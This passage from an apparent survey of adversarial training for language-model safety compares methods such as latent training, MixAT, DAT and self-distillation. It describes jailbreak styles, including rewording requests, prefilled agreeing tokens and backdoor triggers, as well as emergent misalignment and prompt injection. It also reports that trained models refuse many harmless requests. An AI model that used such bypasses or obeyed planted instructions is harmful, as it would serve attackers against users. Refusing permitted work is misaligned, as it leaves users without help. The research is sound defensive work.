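where y_safe is a refusal, y_harm is the harmful answer, and x_u and y_u are a prompt and answer from a collection of harmless conversations. The toward term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the away term makes the harmful answer less likely. The away term has no lower limit, since halving the answer's probability always reduces the loss by 0.69, however small that probability already is. A model could keep reducing the loss this way while losing other abilities. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost stop optimising the toward and away terms once they pass a cut-off, and use the utility term to keep the model helpful.

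Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, and training with one variant of the method took 299 times less compute in total than R2D2. In these tests, resistance to the shifted vectors carried over to text, even though the vectors usually match no real word. After continuous training of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% for R2D2. Fine-tuning Gemma, a smaller model, without attacks did not make it more robust.

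Models can also learn to react to the style of a request. Most of the harmful requests used to train the R2D2 model were commands, and the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The same change in wording also led it to answer harmful requests. Standard multiple-choice tests can miss this problem because researchers often run them without chat formatting, and the model behaves differently without it.

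Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack the activations deeper inside the network. If f turns the prompt into activations and g turns these into an answer, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harm}}\big)$$

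In practice, latent training attacks four layers at once. The researchers expected this to generalise better because deeper layers represent a text's meaning more abstractly than its wording. On Llama-3-8B, adding attacks on both embeddings and activations to ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 14.3% to 3.3%, but also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 63.9% to 61.3%. Latent training also takes little computation because, like continuous training, it follows gradients instead of searching over words. On Llama-2-7B, it took over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

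Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to remove a hidden behaviour implanted in a model, and could strengthen it. Latent attacks worked better on five other models that behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a secret trigger. For one of them, a safety score on prompts with the trigger was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 when latent attacks were added. The researchers did not use the trigger in training, but they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was.

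### Combining paraphrases with continuous attacks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, paraphrase harmful requests and then attack the embeddings of the paraphrases. About half of the training batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests. The researchers tested 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if at least one attack got a harmful answer. They also measured helpfulness with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are the results for Zephyr:

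| Training | Requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding attacks only | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases and embedding attacks in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Embedding attacks on paraphrases (MixAT) | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on paraphrases and training on embedding attacks protected against different kinds of attack, so using both helped far more than using either alone. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the model answered only 40% of harmless requests, down from 98%. The attacks also had to be recomputed as the model changed during training. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the attacks in advance on the original Llama model, the share of successful attacks rose from 25%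 to 52.5%. Adding some optimised prompts to the training data lowered it to 15%, but training took about eight times as long.

### Two sources of error

Developers want a low worst-case loss on every prompt that people might write, but they can only train on a finite collection. Hu and colleagues point out that the collection may leave out natural ways of making a request, such as putting it in the past tense, and that the attack used in training may be too weak to find the most damaging change to a prompt in the collection. Continuous and latent training mainly address weak attacks and do little about gaps in the collection.

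Image researchers have improved coverage with generated pictures, and Hu and colleagues do the same with generated prompts. An ordinary language model writes an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in any part of a text, so it can also start from an answer and write prompts that might lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective at getting a harmful answer from the model they wanted to protect. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then minimises

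$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The average runs over harmful answers y and generated prompts x, which improves coverage. The maximum over δ is the continuous attack on each prompt's embeddings, limited only by its number of gradient steps. The brackets contain the away and toward terms from continuous training.

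The KL term replaces the utility term and compares the model with p_θ₀, a frozen copy from before adversarial training, on harmless prompts D_ret. If the copy answers a harmless question with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 when the model refuses half the time and 3.8 when it refuses 99% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages the model from becoming safe by refusing everything, and λ controls the penalty's strength.

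Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the coverage error. If the loss lies between −M and M, the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on natural prompts by at most 2Mη, where η measures how much the two distributions of prompts differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The value of η is unknown. The bound also assumes prompts taken directly from the diffusion model, but training used only the most effective 16 in every 1,000.

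### Results on Llama and Qwen

The main tests used 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. They applied five kinds of attack: optimised text added to the request, rewriting by another language model, random variations in spelling and word order, repeated attempts with the unchanged request, and prompts written by a diffusion model. For Llama-3-8B, the table shows the share of behaviours that each attack elicited, the share elicited by at least one attack, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. The MixAT model is the version also trained on optimised prompts.

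| Training | Optimised text | Rewriting | Random variations | Repeated attempts | Diffusion prompts | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
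| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's large lead comes from the diffusion prompts. Adding up the other four columns shows that those attacks together broke at most 17% of behaviours after continuous training, 10% after MixAT and 18% after DAT. The test behaviours were new to the DAT model, but unlike the others it had trained on prompts written in the same way as the diffusion prompts. The 36% is therefore not a fair estimate of how DAT would do against a new kind of attack.

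The results for the older methods are a better example of failure on unseen prompts. Attacks on the MixAT model succeeded for 15% of requests in its developers' own tests but for 77% of behaviours here, almost entirely because of one additional attack. There is also some evidence that diffusion prompts resemble natural requests. When Hu and colleagues tested prompts that had worked on Llama against five other models, the diffusion prompts transferred much better than optimised text or random variations.

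On Llama, DAT lowered helpfulness from 0.66 to 0.46, so the model refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Continuous training lowered helpfulness by the same amount, so DAT's extra coverage did not reduce it further. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, the DAT model answered fewer harmless requests (46.4%) than the continuously trained model (54.4%) or the original model (74.8%), though DAT reduced the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack to 18%, compared with 93% for continuous training.

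Both parts of DAT were necessary. Without the embedding attack, random variations broke 88% of behaviours. Using more training prompts per behaviour also helped, reducing the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective raised the rate to 61%, which was worse than training on a single good prompt. (These figures were measured at equal helpfulness, so the 22% differs from the 32% in the table.) Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study of image classifiers also found that the quality of generated data could matter more than the quantity. But Hu and colleagues judged the effectiveness of prompts on the model they were training, so their comparison cannot show whether the good prompts were typical of natural language or just suited to that model.

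Another way to use a fixed set of attacks is to give the harder ones more weight, as Group DRO does with groups. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of reweighting to continuous training.

### Learning to recover in the middle of an answer

DAT did less well in a later test by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026). In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, they tried the same five kinds of attack on the published DAT models, and at least one attack succeeded on 47% of behaviours for Llama and 44% for Qwen. Most of the difference from the earlier results came from using another language model to rewrite the prompts, which succeeded on 38% of behaviours for Llama, compared with 8% before. Success rates for such attacks depend on how the tester implements them and how many attempts they allow.

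Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that training on a fixed refusal teaches a model how to begin a safe answer, but not what to do if its answer has already begun by agreeing. Eight or fewer tokens of agreement were enough to stop the DAT version of Qwen from refusing directly. Most of its continuations were empty or garbled, and a minority complied with the request. The model had also learned to repeat one sentence, which made up 99.66% of its 100,000 responses to harmful requests.

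Their alternative lets the model answer an attacked prompt x̃ and corrects it throughout the answer. A frozen copy of the model sees the plain request x, which it normally refuses. At each of the R tokens in the answer, the method compares the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$\frac1R\sum_{t=1}^{R}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,\,y_{<t})\ \|\ p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

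Minimising this makes the model under attack behave like the copy that was not attacked, even when its answer starts badly. This works only if the copy would itself return to refusing, so for Llama the researchers also instructed the copy to refuse. They trained only on answers judged harmful and applied the same kind of KL penalty to harmless prompts. After one round of training, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest requests with that penalty and none without it.

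| Training | Llama, broken by at least one attack | Llama, harmless requests answered | Qwen, broken by at least one attack | Qwen, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 14% | 31.2% |
| DAT, then self-distillation | not given | not given | 1% | 35.2% |

The helpfulness figures from the two studies are not comparable, because the original Llama model scored 80% in this study and 66% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Llama was much more robust and slightly more helpful with self-distillation than with DAT. On Qwen, self-distillation made the model refuse far more harmless requests. It refused 64% of those with figurative language, compared with 4% for the original model. It also called stopping a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it.

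Self-distillation had an advantage in this comparison because its training included the kinds of attack used in the test, although they were aimed at other behaviours. The one exception was Qwen, which did not train on repeated attempts with the unchanged request. The low figures show that a model can learn to resist familiar kinds of attack when they are applied to new subjects, but they are much weaker evidence that it would resist attacks nobody has thought of yet.

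### Keeping a narrow task from changing general behaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful even when nobody attacks it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending self-harm. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a concern for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

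Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to prevent it during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security, and then asked it general questions. One defence was a KL penalty towards the original model θ₀:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

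DAT applies its KL penalty to harmless prompts, so the model can still change on harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, where it directly opposes what the customer wants the model to learn. To measure this side effect, they also trained models on arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings.

Another penalty limits changes in the model's internal features. Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training moves the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation does something similar with a prompt that tells the model to be evil. The last two methods in the table mix in 5% of ordinary conversations, either at random or by selection. The misalignment and incoherence figures are averages over the four datasets.

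| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers | Correct on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on feature changes | 18.8% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random conversations | 2.2% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Selected conversations | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.1% |

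The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment and produced the most coherent answers, but the model did not learn the swapped arithmetic at all. This may be an extreme case, because on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

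Persona steering did well in these tests but failed when combined with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. When steering was added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected conversations. They choose examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does, using the score

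$$s=\frac{\ell_{\text{misaligned}}-\ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{original}}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the original scores about 0.5. The misaligned models come from the other datasets, so the method does not need to know in advance what the customer's data will contain. Refusals tend to score highly, but training on them made answers less coherent, so the researchers filter them out. Most of the table's figures come from single training runs, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

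### What developers report

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models also report using adversarial training, often against prompt injection, in which a web page, email or document contains instructions meant to take control of an AI system that reads it.

In 2026, OpenAI described training an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to compete against a varied set of defending models, using as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its production models. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier, though this ratio does not show how often the newer model still fails.

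Training also continues after release. In December 2025 OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by giving the agent in its Atlas browser a newly adversarially trained model. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said it keeps training its agents against its best automated attacker and prioritises "the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, and SecurityWeek reported that Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the attacks this system found, teaching the model to ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's request.

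Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers that scan incoming content for hidden commands. OpenAI calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Google's Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and move on, because the models and the content they read keep changing.
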